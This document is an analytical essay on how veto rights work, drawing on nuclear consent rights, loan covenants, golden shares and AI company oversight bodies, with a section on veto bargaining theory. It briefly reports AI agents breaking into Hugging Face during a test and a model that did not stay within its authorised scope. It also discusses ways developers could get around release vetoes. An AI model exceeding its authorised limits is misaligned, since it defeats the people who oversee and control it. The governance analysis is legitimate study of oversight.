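These rights cover more than the fuel that the United States sells. If a partner puts Australian uranium in an American-supplied reactor, the American veto also covers the plutonium that forms, so the veto can last for decades after the reactor is sold. But it doesn't cover a plant that the partner builds itself and supplies only with material from elsewhere.

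Section 123 also gives the United States a positive right to demand the return of what it supplied if a partner that had no nuclear weapons tests a nuclear explosive. The drafters evidently did not think a right to refuse future activities would be enough in that case.

### Japan's request to reprocess

In 1977 Japan was about to start a reprocessing plant at Tokai, and much of the spent fuel for it had come from the United States. Under a 1968 agreement, the two governments first had to agree that inspectors could effectively safeguard the plant. President Carter had just announced that the United States would indefinitely defer commercial reprocessing at home, partly because India had used plutonium from a civilian programme in its 1974 nuclear test.

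Japan had strong arguments for approval. It imported nearly all its energy, it had already built the plant, and European countries could reprocess fuel supplied by the United States without American permission. A refusal would have left an ally with an expensive idle plant and a reason to buy its fuel elsewhere. But approval would have made it harder for Carter to persuade other countries to give up reprocessing.

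In September 1977 the two governments agreed that Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over two years, less than a quarter of the plant's nominal capacity for that period. In return, Japan postponed a facility for converting the plutonium into a form usable in fuel and agreed to study methods that would not produce pure plutonium. The American veto slowed the programme and changed its design, but only because Japan still wanted to go ahead on those terms.

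The governments extended this temporary arrangement several times. In 1988 a new agreement gave Japan advance consent for thirty years to reprocess spent fuel at listed facilities and to send it to Britain and France for reprocessing. The United States could suspend its consent if the risk of proliferation or the threat to its national security rose significantly. The new agreement greatly weakened the veto in everyday use, because Japan no longer had to wait for approval and could continue unless the United States suspended its consent.

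The agreement has continued automatically since July 2018, and either government can end it with six months' notice. Japan therefore still had its advance consent at the start of 2026. It held roughly 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it in Britain and France. That would be enough for more than 5,000 bombs at 8 kilograms each, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) planning figure for a first bomb.

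Japan had intended to use the plutonium as reactor fuel, but its fast-reactor programme failed and most of its ordinary reactors shut down after the Fukushima accident of 2011. An American right to refuse reprocessing could limit how much plutonium Japan separated, but it could not make Japan use it. The threat of ending the agreement may have helped a little. In the month the agreement first rolled over, after American pressure, Japan's atomic energy commission said it would reduce the stockpile.

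Japan has not built a nuclear weapon, but it is hard to tell how much the American veto contributed, since Japan also relies on American protection, has accepted international inspections and has a public that strongly opposes nuclear weapons.

South Korea has had a harder time getting approval. It had a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, and it cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant in 1976 after the United States threatened to withhold a loan for a reactor. That threat was more useful than any consent right over fuel. When South Korea later asked for the same freedom as Japan, it negotiated with the United States for years. Their 2015 agreement permitted some early steps of reprocessing research and created a commission to consider low-level enrichment, but it gave no advance consent to enrich.

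In November 2025 the United States said it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, consistent with American law and the two countries' 2015 nuclear agreement. This was a political commitment to work towards approval, but it did not grant approval. Unless the governments amend the agreement, it runs until 2035, and South Korea needs American consent before it enriches American-supplied uranium.

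### Why inspection is not a veto

The IAEA can inspect and report, but it can't block anything. Sahoo and colleagues nonetheless treat inspection as a form of veto power, because a refusal to certify compliance damages a state's standing and can lead to sanctions. They concede that the agency can't impose those sanctions and has to refer violations to the United Nations Security Council.

The consequences of a violation are also less automatic than they say. The agency's governing board has to decide that a state has broken its obligations, and the Security Council then has to decide what to do. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions and so protect a violator. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, but the Council did not impose its first sanctions until December 2006, and Iran began enriching uranium in between. North Korea expelled the inspectors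 in 2002, withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Inspection can still make a veto more useful when someone other than the inspector holds it. Before the United States approves another country's reprocessing, current US law requires officials to consider whether they would learn of any diversion of plutonium well before that country could turn it into a bomb. They depend on IAEA inspectors for much of that warning.

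## What do blocking rights achieve in companies, AI developers included?

Companies often give lenders, investors and sometimes governments a right to block particular decisions. These rights are fairly good at keeping money and plants inside a company, and much worse at getting managers to use those assets well. OpenAI has created a similar right to block the release of its models, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone has used it.

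### What lenders forbid

A company that borrows usually agrees to covenants, which are promises to the lender that last until the loan is repaid. Typical covenants stop the company from paying large dividends, borrowing more or selling important assets without the lender's consent. Lenders want covenants because a company's owners keep whatever is left after the debt is paid, and so can gain from choices that make repayment less likely.

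Smith and Warner (1979), in *On financial contracting*, found that bond contracts handle this conflict by restricting dividends and further borrowing. They observed no extensive direct restrictions on what a company produces or invests in, and concluded that such restrictions would be expensive. A lender can tell from the accounts whether a company has paid a dividend, but to tell whether it has chosen the best factory, the lender would have to know the business about as well as the managers do. Bank loans do sometimes cap a company's capital spending, but a cap can't make the company build a factory it needs.

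Loan covenants are a little stronger than a pure veto because a lender can usually demand early repayment if the company breaks one. That is a positive right, and threatening to use it can give the lender a say in what the company does next.

### Why owners turn down a good investment

*Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1976) shows that debt can lead owners to refuse a worthwhile investment. Suppose a company has no cash, no other assets and one investment opportunity, which costs 100 million dollars and will produce an asset worth 130 million. The company owes 50 million, due after the opportunity expires. If the owners put in the 100 million, they keep only 80 million after repaying the lender. They would lose 20 million on a project that creates 30 million of value, so they don't invest.

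In general, let $V$ be the value of the asset, $I$ the cost of the investment and $P$ the debt due. Owners with no debt invest whenever $V > I$, but owners with debt invest only if

$$V > I + P$$

In the example, the company therefore passes up every project worth between 100 and 150 million, and the lender gets nothing instead of 50 million. A right to block investments doesn't help the lender, because the loss comes from the owners' refusal to invest.

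Myers thought it practically impossible for the loan contract to require the company to make every worthwhile investment. Limited liability means that a court can't make shareholders put in more money. Each shareholder could sign a personal guarantee, but few would want to, since the benefit would go to all of them. A court would also need to know what the project was worth, and usually only the managers can estimate that. Managers who would rather not invest can give a pessimistic estimate, or run the project badly enough to make the estimate true. Myers wrote that no sane lawyer would draft a duty to "abstain from suboptimal decisions". The company could put the 100 million aside and promise to invest it whatever happens. A court could enforce that promise, but the company would then have to invest even if the asset turned out to be worth only 60 million.

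The two sides could also renegotiate. If the lender cut the debt to 20 million, the owners would gain 10 million by investing, and the lender would get 20 million instead of nothing. But the lender would first have to find out that the project was worth 130 million, and the owners would have an incentive to understate its value.

A veto works much better if the money is already inside the company. Suppose the company has 100 million in cash. If the owners can pay it out as a dividend, they get 100 million, which is more than the 80 million they would get from investing it, and the lender gets nothing. If the lender can veto dividends, the owners' alternative to investing is to leave the cash in the bank, which would be worth only 50 million to them after they repay the debt, so they invest. The veto alone is enough to get the lender a good investment because the cash has to stay in the company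 and investing is the best remaining use for it.

Myers regarded this as a partial solution, in part because owners with debt tend to prefer risk. Suppose the company can spend its 100 million on either a safe project worth 110 million or a gamble with an even chance of returning 180 million or nothing. The gamble returns 90 million on average, less than it costs. But if it succeeded, the owners would keep 130 million after repaying the lender 50 million, so they would average 65 million, compared with 60 million from the safe project. They therefore choose the gamble, and the lender's average repayment falls from 50 million to 25 million. A veto over dividends also does nothing once the cash has run out, which is when a struggling company most needs new money.

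Something similar could happen with an AI model. If a developer can't release a model to everyone, offering it to vetted defenders may become the most profitable option left, and the developer may do so voluntarily. But a veto over release doesn't tie up the developer's chips and staff the way a veto over dividends ties up cash. The developer can also shelve the model and use those chips and staff to build its successor.

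### Investors' protective provisions

Investors in start-ups usually negotiate protective provisions, which list decisions the company can't take without their consent. These often include selling the company, changing its charter and issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs. Investors can use the provisions to block a sale at a low price, but not to find a buyer at a higher one. If they block a new round of funding when the company is running out of money, the company may fail. Investors who want more than a veto have to bargain for it separately, for example by asking for seats on the board.

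What these vetoes can block depends heavily on their exact wording. The venture capital firm Benchmark could veto changes to the charter of Juniper, a financial company, that would harm Benchmark's shares. In 2002 Juniper planned to get the same result by merging with its own subsidiary, and a Delaware court declined to stop it because the veto did not expressly cover mergers.

### Golden shares

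A golden share gives its holder special rights over a company, usually vetoes, however small the holder's stake. Britain used golden shares when it privatised state companies in the 1980s, and Brazil kept one in the aircraft maker Embraer. In January 2019 the Brazilian government said it would not veto Embraer's plan to sell control of its commercial aircraft business to Boeing. Boeing abandoned the deal in April 2020, and the golden share gave the government no way to make Boeing complete it.

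The United States government received a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the firm for nearly 15 billion dollars. Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025) lists the decisions that need the government's written consent, including closing or idling plants, moving production or jobs abroad, and cutting Nippon's promised investment. President Trump or someone he designates holds the right to give or refuse consent while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments hold it under any other president.

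On paper this is a set of prohibitions. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the charter text, which bars US Steel from taking the listed steps without consent, "either directly or indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise". That wording closes the kind of gap that Juniper used. According to S&P Global (2025), the company can't close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before 18 June 2027, or any other plant before 18 June 2035. There are exceptions for temporary idling and acts of God.

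### A veto that kept a plant running

The government's right over Granite City soon mattered. The plant had stopped making its own steel in 2023 and was rolling slabs made elsewhere. Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025) reports that in September US Steel said it would stop processing slabs there and concentrate the work at plants in Pennsylvania and Indiana. It promised not to lay off any of the roughly 800 workers or cut their pay. On 19 September it said it would keep supplying the plant with slabs "indefinitely" after all. Three days later the White House said it had blocked the original decision by threatening to use the golden share.

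If the White House is right, the veto worked as an order to continue, since US Steel couldn't have complied by doing nothing. Trump (2025) described the right in much the same way in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, writing that the golden share let him "ensure the company continues operating" its American plants.

A ban on idling is a rather vague order, though. US Steel had planned to keep paying people at a plant with no slabs to process, and the steelworkers' union accused it of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments. The ban doesn't settle how much steel a plant must process, how well it must run or who will buy the steel. The government could negotiate over these things, but would be relying on the company's fear of a refusal.

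It's also unclear whether the government ever formally used the right. US Steel would not discuss the White House's claim at the time. In 2026 its chief executive, David Burritt, denied that the president had vetoed the decision, in CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*, though he accepted that closing a plant would need approval. A year after the deal closed, a reporter asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether the government had exercised the golden share. He replied "a little bit", but CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"* reports that he also indicated it had not needed to. These accounts may be compatible, since Lutnick could have threatened a veto and US Steel could have backed down before anyone issued one.

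In December 2025 U.S. Steel began restarting one of Granite City's two blast furnaces. The company's *U. S. Steel to Restart Granite City's Blast Furnace B* (2025) attributes this to customer demand. That's plausible, and a ban on idling could hardly have caused the restart, since U.S. Steel could have complied by leaving the furnace cold. The government did get Nippon to promise almost $11 billion of new investment by 2028, but it did so before the sale, when it could still block the purchase.

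### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, among its members. Altman left the committee in September 2024, and OpenAI announced that it would become an independent committee of the board. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns.

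This commitment became firmer in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to oppose the change. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Under the Delaware terms:

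- the committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business;
- it can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it;
- its chair does not sit on the board of the business, but can attend that board's meetings and receives its safety information;
- on safety and security questions, directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not returns to shareholders.

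The committee can require safety measures before a model is released, which amounts to conditional approval. It depends on the company's managers for most of what it knows. Its explicit power to halt applies to releases, so that power would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. The committee's power to require safety measures might also cover internal testing.

### The Deployment Safety Board

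OpenAI and Microsoft earlier had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve either company's use of the most capable OpenAI models before launch. In late 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that the board then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used OpenAI's model. In 2025 Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal also reported that Microsoft had skipped the approval, and that OpenAI's independent directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

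Microsoft had the model on its own servers and could run it without the board's help. In this respect the board was much weaker than the American officers who held the keys to Thor's warheads. Without technical enforcement, an approval rule depends on the proposer remembering to ask, and on the veto holder objecting if it doesn't.

### Electing directors instead of blocking releases

Anthropic instead gave a special class of shares to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The shares let the trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors, and the company designed the arrangement so that they would eventually elect a majority. Their choices have included the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025.

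Electing directors is a positive right, although an indirect one. The trustees can't halt a particular release. If they object to a launch planned for next week, they can argue with the directors or try to replace the ones they elected, and any new directors would have to persuade the rest of the board in time. That would probably be too slow for an emergency. But unlike someone who holds only a veto, a board can also change the company's plans, pay for better security or replace the chief executive.

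A sufficiently large majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong.

The OpenAI Foundation can halt releases through its committee and appoint the directors of the business, which looks stronger on paper than a veto alone. But when the reorganisation took effect, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation would mostly have been checking its own members.

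### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised.

The report attributes the decision to OpenAI as a company, and no use of the committee's veto has become public. OpenAI's managers may have decided on their own, or they may have expected the committee to refuse. It's even possible that the committee refused and nobody said so. The case therefore shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a model it had planned to sell, but it isn't evidence that the veto works.

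### Asking for a name, a date, a number and a stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for cases like this. They would ask every developer who can stop a system, and would accept an answer only if it contains:

- an identifiable person who owns the decision, not a committee or a job title;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect, or will;
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
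- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that nobody has done either.

They would rather read "we have not yet stopped anything" than a description of a process. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions and so have an interest in companies keeping such records, but the test still seems sensible.

OpenAI's committee clearly meets only the test's date requirement. It has a named chair, but the power belongs to the committee as a whole, and OpenAI does not appear to publish how many releases the committee has challenged or changed. In a November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or required changes to a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. This lack of disclosure is the most serious failure, since a plain "no" would have met the requirement.

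The Deployment Safety Board does worse, because in the best-known story about it, Microsoft launched a test without its approval. Anthropic's Trust has no power to block a release. Its trustees might influence one through the directors, but outsiders would find it hard to trace a particular decision to them.

US Steel's golden share is easier to check because the public knows whom to ask. The president's letter of 20 November 2025 names William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, as the person who exercises the consent rights. Whether the government has used those rights is disputed.

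Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against judging a supervisor by the number of stops, and put more weight on the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. Frequent stops could mean that the supervisor is alert, or that the work it reviews is poor. Counting changed decisions would include Granite City even if nobody issued a formal veto. But their test still covers only whether someone can stop a system, so a developer could pass it with a named official who blocks every useful release.

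### Evaluators and auditors

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 will have an employee's access to the company. Anthropic compared the idea to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three things its plan leaves out:

- money that doesn't come from the bank's goodwill;
- a known series of steps from a question to a warning to an order;
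- the power to act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

Without these, an evaluator can warn about a release but can't stop it.

Company auditors can't stop a business from trading either, but they can do it great damage by refusing to approve its accounts, because other people insist on audited accounts. A loan covenant may require them, for instance, so a missing approval can let the lender demand its money back. Evaluators of AI models could gain similar influence if insurers, cloud providers or large customers refused to deal with a developer that lacked their approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest something close to this, making supervision a condition of funding, insurance and computing power.

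Auditing also shows the danger of letting a company pay the people who assess it. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions, and Andersen approved its books before both firms collapsed. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose paying AI evaluators from a fund that all participating developers finance and an independent body runs. They would also make the evaluators supervisors, with a contractual right to halt a short list of actions: very large training runs, the release of models above a stated level of capability, and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment.

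A contract like that would be a real veto, and it would cover harms that occur before release. But it would bind only the developers that signed it, and one that faced losing years of work could withdraw or move the project abroad. A developer that signed alone might also fall behind its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that the right to halt training and releases take effect only once an agreed number of developers have signed.

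## How does a veto change what is proposed?

A proposer that expects a block will usually propose something milder, so a veto can change decisions even if its holder never uses it. How much milder depends mainly on what happens if the proposal is blocked. A veto holder that would be badly off after a block has little bargaining power.

### The agenda-setter model

In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much spending such officials can get voters to approve. They assumed that the official, whom they called the setter, wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want. If the voters reject the proposal, spending goes to a fallback level that the law specifies, such as zero or last year's budget.

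The same reasoning works for a developer and a regulator with a veto. Suppose a scale of permissiveness runs from 0, where nobody can use a powerful new capability, to 10, where anyone can use it without safeguards. The developer would most like 8 and the veto holder 2. Each cares only about how far the outcome is from its favourite, a simplification that Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, also use. The developer then reasons backwards:

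1. The veto holder will accept any proposal that is at least as close to 2 as the default outcome is.
2. The developer can therefore work out which proposals would pass.
3. It puts forward whichever of these is closest to 8.

Suppose a block leads to 0. The veto holder's favourite is 2, so it will accept anything up to 4, and the developer offers 4. For the veto holder, this is no better than blocking, since 4 and 0 are equally far from 2, but it is much better than the 8 the developer would have chosen without a veto.

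Now suppose rivals are about to release similar models, so that a block would lead to 7. The veto holder won't accept anything above 7 and the developer doesn't want anything below it, so the result is 7. A block might also lead to 10, perhaps because users would switch to a rival's published weights that have no safeguards. The veto holder would then prefer 8 to a block, so the developer gets the 8 it wanted.

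If $q$ is the default outcome, the result $x$ is

$$x = \min(8,\; 2 + |q - 2|)$$

| A block leads to | The veto holder accepts | Result | Points gained by having a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | only 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 to 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | anything | 8 | 0 |

The legal right is the same in every row, but its value to the holder ranges from 6 points to nothing.

Although this veto holder prefers strict outcomes, it would do better with a default that allows some releases than with a total ban. If the developer could release up to level 2 without asking, the default would rise from 0 to 2 and the result would fall from 4 to 2. Romer and Rosenthal found the same "seemingly perverse" effect in school budgets. Voters can be better off if officials may levy some tax without their approval, because officials can then no longer threaten them with no school funding at all.

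Their other example is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve, even though the best size for a new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. Similarly, if hospitals badly needed an AI model, a regulator that could only ban it outright might approve a much looser release than it wanted, because a ban would be worse.

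A veto also helps much less if its holder wants more of something. Suppose instead that the developer wants 2, the veto holder wants 8, and a block leads to 0. The developer proposes 2 and the veto holder accepts, because 0 is even further from 8. Cameron and McCarty cite a statistical study of US federal spending by Kiewiet and McCubbins that fits this pattern. It found that the veto gave presidents a lot of power to cut budgets but much less to raise them.

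### Evidence from school budgets

Romer and Rosenthal suggested Oregon as a test of their theory. A school district there could levy a certain amount each year without a vote, and needed the voters' approval for anything above it. This fallback amount grew by 6 per cent a year from a base that depended on what the district had spent in 1916. Two similar districts could therefore have very different fallbacks for reasons that current officials couldn't influence, and in many districts the fallback was zero. If the theory is right, districts with a low fallback should spend more than otherwise similar districts. If officials proposed what the middle voter wanted, the fallback shouldn't matter.

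Oregon later changed the rule. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected its proposal could still spend at least as much as in the previous year, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) studied this change in *The twilight of the setter* and found that the new fallback sharply limited officials' ability to get large budgets approved by threatening voters with the alternative.

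The theory fits some proposers better than others. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied budget referendums in 544 New York school districts in 1975–76. Large districts seemed to push for the biggest budget they could get, while small ones proposed something closer to what the middle voter wanted. The Oregon result is good evidence that the default affects what voters will accept, but Oregon's default was much simpler than the one a regulator of frontier models faces. State law fixed the fallback budget in advance, whereas a regulator has to guess what rivals will release.

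### Uncertainty and reputation

If the developer and the veto holder each know what the other wants, nothing is blocked, because the developer proposes only what the veto holder will accept. Cameron and McCarty conclude that rare vetoes are not evidence of a weak veto. In the example where a block leads to 0, the veto moves the result from 8 to 4 even though nothing is blocked.

Blocks happen when the proposer misjudges the veto holder. Suppose a block leads to 0 and the developer isn't sure whether it faces a strict regulator, whose favourite outcome is 2, or a moderate one, whose favourite is 3.5. A strict regulator accepts up to 4 and a moderate one accepts up to 7. The developer can offer 4, which either would accept, or gamble on 7. If $\pi$ is the probability that the regulator is strict, the gamble is worth taking when

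$$(1 - \pi) \cdot 1 + \pi \cdot 8 < 4$$

The left side is the developer's average distance from 8 if it gambles, and the right side is its distance if it plays safe. The developer should gamble if $\pi$ is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If it gambles and the regulator is strict, the regulator blocks the release and the developer gets 0, when playing safe would have got it 4.

A moderate regulator would therefore like to seem strict. If the developer believes it is, the developer offers 4, which is only half a point from the moderate regulator's favourite. Charles Cameron's book *Veto Bargaining* (2000) analyses how presidents can use vetoes to build a reputation for toughness. A president may veto a bill he prefers to current law, hoping Congress will think he is tougher than he is and send him a better one.

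This is risky because there may be no second bill. Suppose there's an even chance that the developer drops the project after a block. If the developer does come back, it assumes that the regulator is strict and offers 4. A moderate regulator that blocks would then end up at either 4 or 0, an average of 2 points from its favourite, so it will accept a first offer only up to 5.5. The chance of a second offer therefore lowers the most the developer can get from a moderate regulator from 7 to 5.5. Cameron and McCarty report that being able to try again makes no difference to the result when there is no uncertainty about the regulator.

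A veto can also affect later proposals through the reputation it builds. Nolan McCarty's *Presidential Reputation and the Veto* (1997) predicts a honeymoon early in a president's term, when Congress makes more generous offers so that he has less reason to build a reputation by vetoing bills. Later in the term, a reputation is worth less to him, so Congress concedes less. Developers might likewise concede more to a new regulator at first, especially if they expect to submit many more models to it.

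Records of American vetoes broadly support these ideas. Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, counts 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, only about 2 per cent of the bills Congress passed. The rate was as high as 20 per cent for very important bills when the president's opponents controlled Congress. When Congress revised a vetoed bill and passed it again, it often moved the bill towards what the president wanted.

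It's hard to measure how far Congress changes bills in advance to avoid a veto, because every American president has had the veto, so there is no comparison group. Researchers on AI vetoes will probably have a similar problem, because developers rarely publish the release plans they abandon.

### Formal and real authority

The calculations so far assume that the veto holder knows where a proposal lies on the scale. In practice, it may have to ask the developer. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little about the options will usually approve whatever a better-informed subordinate recommends, as long as their interests aren't too far apart.

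In their analysis, the superior learns enough to judge the projects for herself with probability $E$, and the subordinate does so with probability $e$. Her favourite project is worth $B$ to her, and his favourite is worth a fraction $\alpha$ of that on average. Leaving out the cost of her research, she can expect

$$E B + (1 - E)\, e\, \alpha B$$

The first term covers the cases where she knows enough to choose for herself. The second covers the cases where only he knows enough, and she approves his choice. If $E$ is 10 per cent and $e$ is 90 per cent, she makes the real decision 10 per cent of the time and he makes it 81 per cent of the time. In the remaining 9 per cent neither knows enough and nothing happens.

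A superior who is informed can substitute her own project, so she has more power than a veto holder with the same knowledge, who can only refuse. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gets most of its information from the managers whose releases it can halt, so its real authority could be well below its formal authority.

Overload and urgency make this worse. Aghion and Tirole mention outside examiners of a doctoral thesis, who usually have to accept it if they weren't involved before it was finished. A regulator that first hears about an AI model a week before launch would be in much the same position.

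An uninformed veto holder can still make the developer prove its case. Aghion and Tirole describe a variant in which one possible project would harm the superior, so she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her evidence that the proposed project is not the harmful one. This works only if she can check the evidence easily. A regulator could therefore demand test results that its own staff can reproduce, which would be much more useful than a developer's assurance that it had tested the model thoroughly.

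### Who chooses the default?

If the veto holder in the example could choose the default, it would choose 2, and the developer could then do no better than propose 2. This assumes the veto holder knows which release corresponds to 2. If only the developer has seen the test results, the veto holder may choose a level of access that sounds cautious but is dangerous or far stricter than necessary.

In *Veto-based delegation* (2008), the economist Tymofiy Mylovanov considered a superior who knows less than her subordinate and can't pay him to be honest. Under his assumptions, a veto with a well-chosen default can achieve as much as any more complicated rule for responding to what the subordinate tells her. Roughly, the subordinate has to dislike the default enough to keep his proposals reasonable, and the superior has to dislike it enough to approve them.

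This is encouraging for anyone designing a veto inside a company, where the superior may well be able to set the default. A regulator can decide what the developer may do after a block, such as continuing with small experiments, but not what rivals and attackers will do. In the example, their actions could make the difference between 0 and 10.

Someone who acts first can also change the default. Cameron describes how the CIA, at President George W. Bush's direction, used waterboarding on terrorism suspects. Congress passed a ban in 2008, but Bush vetoed it and Congress failed to override him, so the CIA could still use the practice. Because Bush could both start a practice and block attempts to end it, he had far more power than the veto alone gave him. A developer can similarly change the default by launching a model before asking for approval. By the time OpenAI and Microsoft's Deployment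 Safety Board reportedly heard about the test of GPT-4 in India, people were already using the model.

### How proposers get around a veto

A proposer who faces a veto can make the proposal milder or look for a way to avoid the veto holder's decision. Most of the good evidence comes from outside AI.

One method is to split a plan into steps that are too small to need approval. If a regulator reviews only changes of more than 2 points on the scale, a developer can go from 2 to 8 in three steps without asking. In 1999, the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for exempting peat extraction and forestry projects below certain sizes from environmental assessment without making sure that companies couldn't avoid assessment by splitting up their projects. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of an AI developer splitting a release to avoid a veto, so this is a prediction.

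A proposer can also relabel its plan or move it elsewhere, and Uber tried both in December 2016. It began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required, arguing that the cars didn't legally count as autonomous because a person sat at the wheel to monitor them. California revoked the cars' registrations. Within a day Uber was moving the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. The block did get Uber to comply in California, where it obtained a permit a few months later. But in March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. California's veto had led Uber to move its tests to a state where California had no power to make them safer.

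An AI developer could relabel a new model as an update to an old one, or launch it first in a country with no veto. Moving the research would be harder, since a developer needs large data centres and staff willing to relocate. Any estimate of how many developers would leave because of a veto is still a guess.

A veto can give the other party more reason to withhold information. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, a subordinate who helps his superior understand the options makes it more likely that she will overrule him. If he would get half of his maximum benefit when she chose, but had a 90 per cent chance of finding and getting his favourite option when she remained uninformed, he would do better by keeping quiet. They predict that when interests differ this much, a subordinate will share more information if his superior has no right to overrule him.

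That result is theoretical, but companies have deceived regulators whose approval they needed. Volkswagen couldn't sell its diesel cars in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency. It fitted almost 600,000 of them with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. The agency had a veto over sales, but it approved the cars because Volkswagen had misled it.

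A developer can also avoid a veto over release by using a model only internally. It might still get much of the benefit by having the model write software or help train a successor. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a developer doing this to escape a veto, so this is also a prediction, but it seems likely to come true if internal use becomes valuable enough.

Sometimes a proposer wants to be refused. Cameron and McCarty describe "blame game" vetoes, where Congress sends the president a popular bill that he is sure to reject, so that voters will think him extreme. Groseclose and McCarty found that major vetoes reduced presidents' approval ratings when the other party controlled Congress. A similar prediction is that a developer could propose a popular but reckless release and blame the regulator when customers didn't get it.

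### Winning changes by threatening to block

A veto holder can win changes that it has no right to order by making its approval conditional on them. The developer will agree if it prefers the changed release to the default outcome and believes that the veto holder would otherwise block. Japan accepted limits on its Tokai reprocessing plant for this reason, and Anthropic may have had the same reason in 2026 when it changed a classifier (a program that screens requests) before its model Fable 5 returned to service.

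The threat to veto has to be believable. If a block leads to 0, the veto holder in the example can credibly threaten to block a release at 8, because it prefers 0 to 8. It can't so easily insist on 2, its favourite, because the developer knows the veto holder would accept 3 rather than end up with 0.

A regulator with a veto could get more by committing itself in advance. Suppose a law obliged it to refuse anything above 2. The developer would then offer 2, which it still prefers to 0. Publishing strict criteria before anyone applies can therefore get the regulator more than judging each release on its merits, if developers don't expect it to make exceptions. But the regulator would then have to refuse a release at 3, even though it would prefer that release to none.

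Commitment does not help the regulator if rivals' releases would make the outcome 7 after a block. The developer would rather accept 7 than offer 2, so it would let the regulator block. The regulator's leverage depends on how much the developer would lose from a block, and competition can reduce that loss considerably.

Many veto threats are not binding, and a president loses nothing by making them. One reason they can still have an effect, according to Cameron's *Veto Bargaining*, is that they can reveal something about what he will accept. A president who would happily sign Congress's favourite bill often has no reason to threaten a veto, so a threat suggests that Congress should offer more. It doesn't reveal how much more, because a moderate president has an incentive to sound like a strict one, and some threats are bluffs. Even so, Cameron found that Congress commonly made concessions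 when presidents threatened to veto bills.

A veto holder that can block only a model's release loses most of its influence once it approves. If the developer had promised to give hospitals free access after launch, it could then break that promise, and the veto holder could do little about it until the developer needed approval for its next model.

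## Why do veto holders block too much or too little?

A veto holder tends to block too much if people blame it more for approving something harmful than for refusing something useful, and too little if it would lose money, allies or information by refusing. Adding veto holders catches more bad proposals but also blocks more good ones, and beyond a certain number the loss outweighs the benefit.

### Blame in drug approval

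In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The FDA can refuse a drug, but it can't make a company develop one.

If the FDA approves a drug that injures people, doctors can often trace the injuries to the drug. But the families of people who die because a drug was delayed rarely learn that a treatment was waiting for approval. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt said in 1974 that he couldn't find a single congressional investigation into a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

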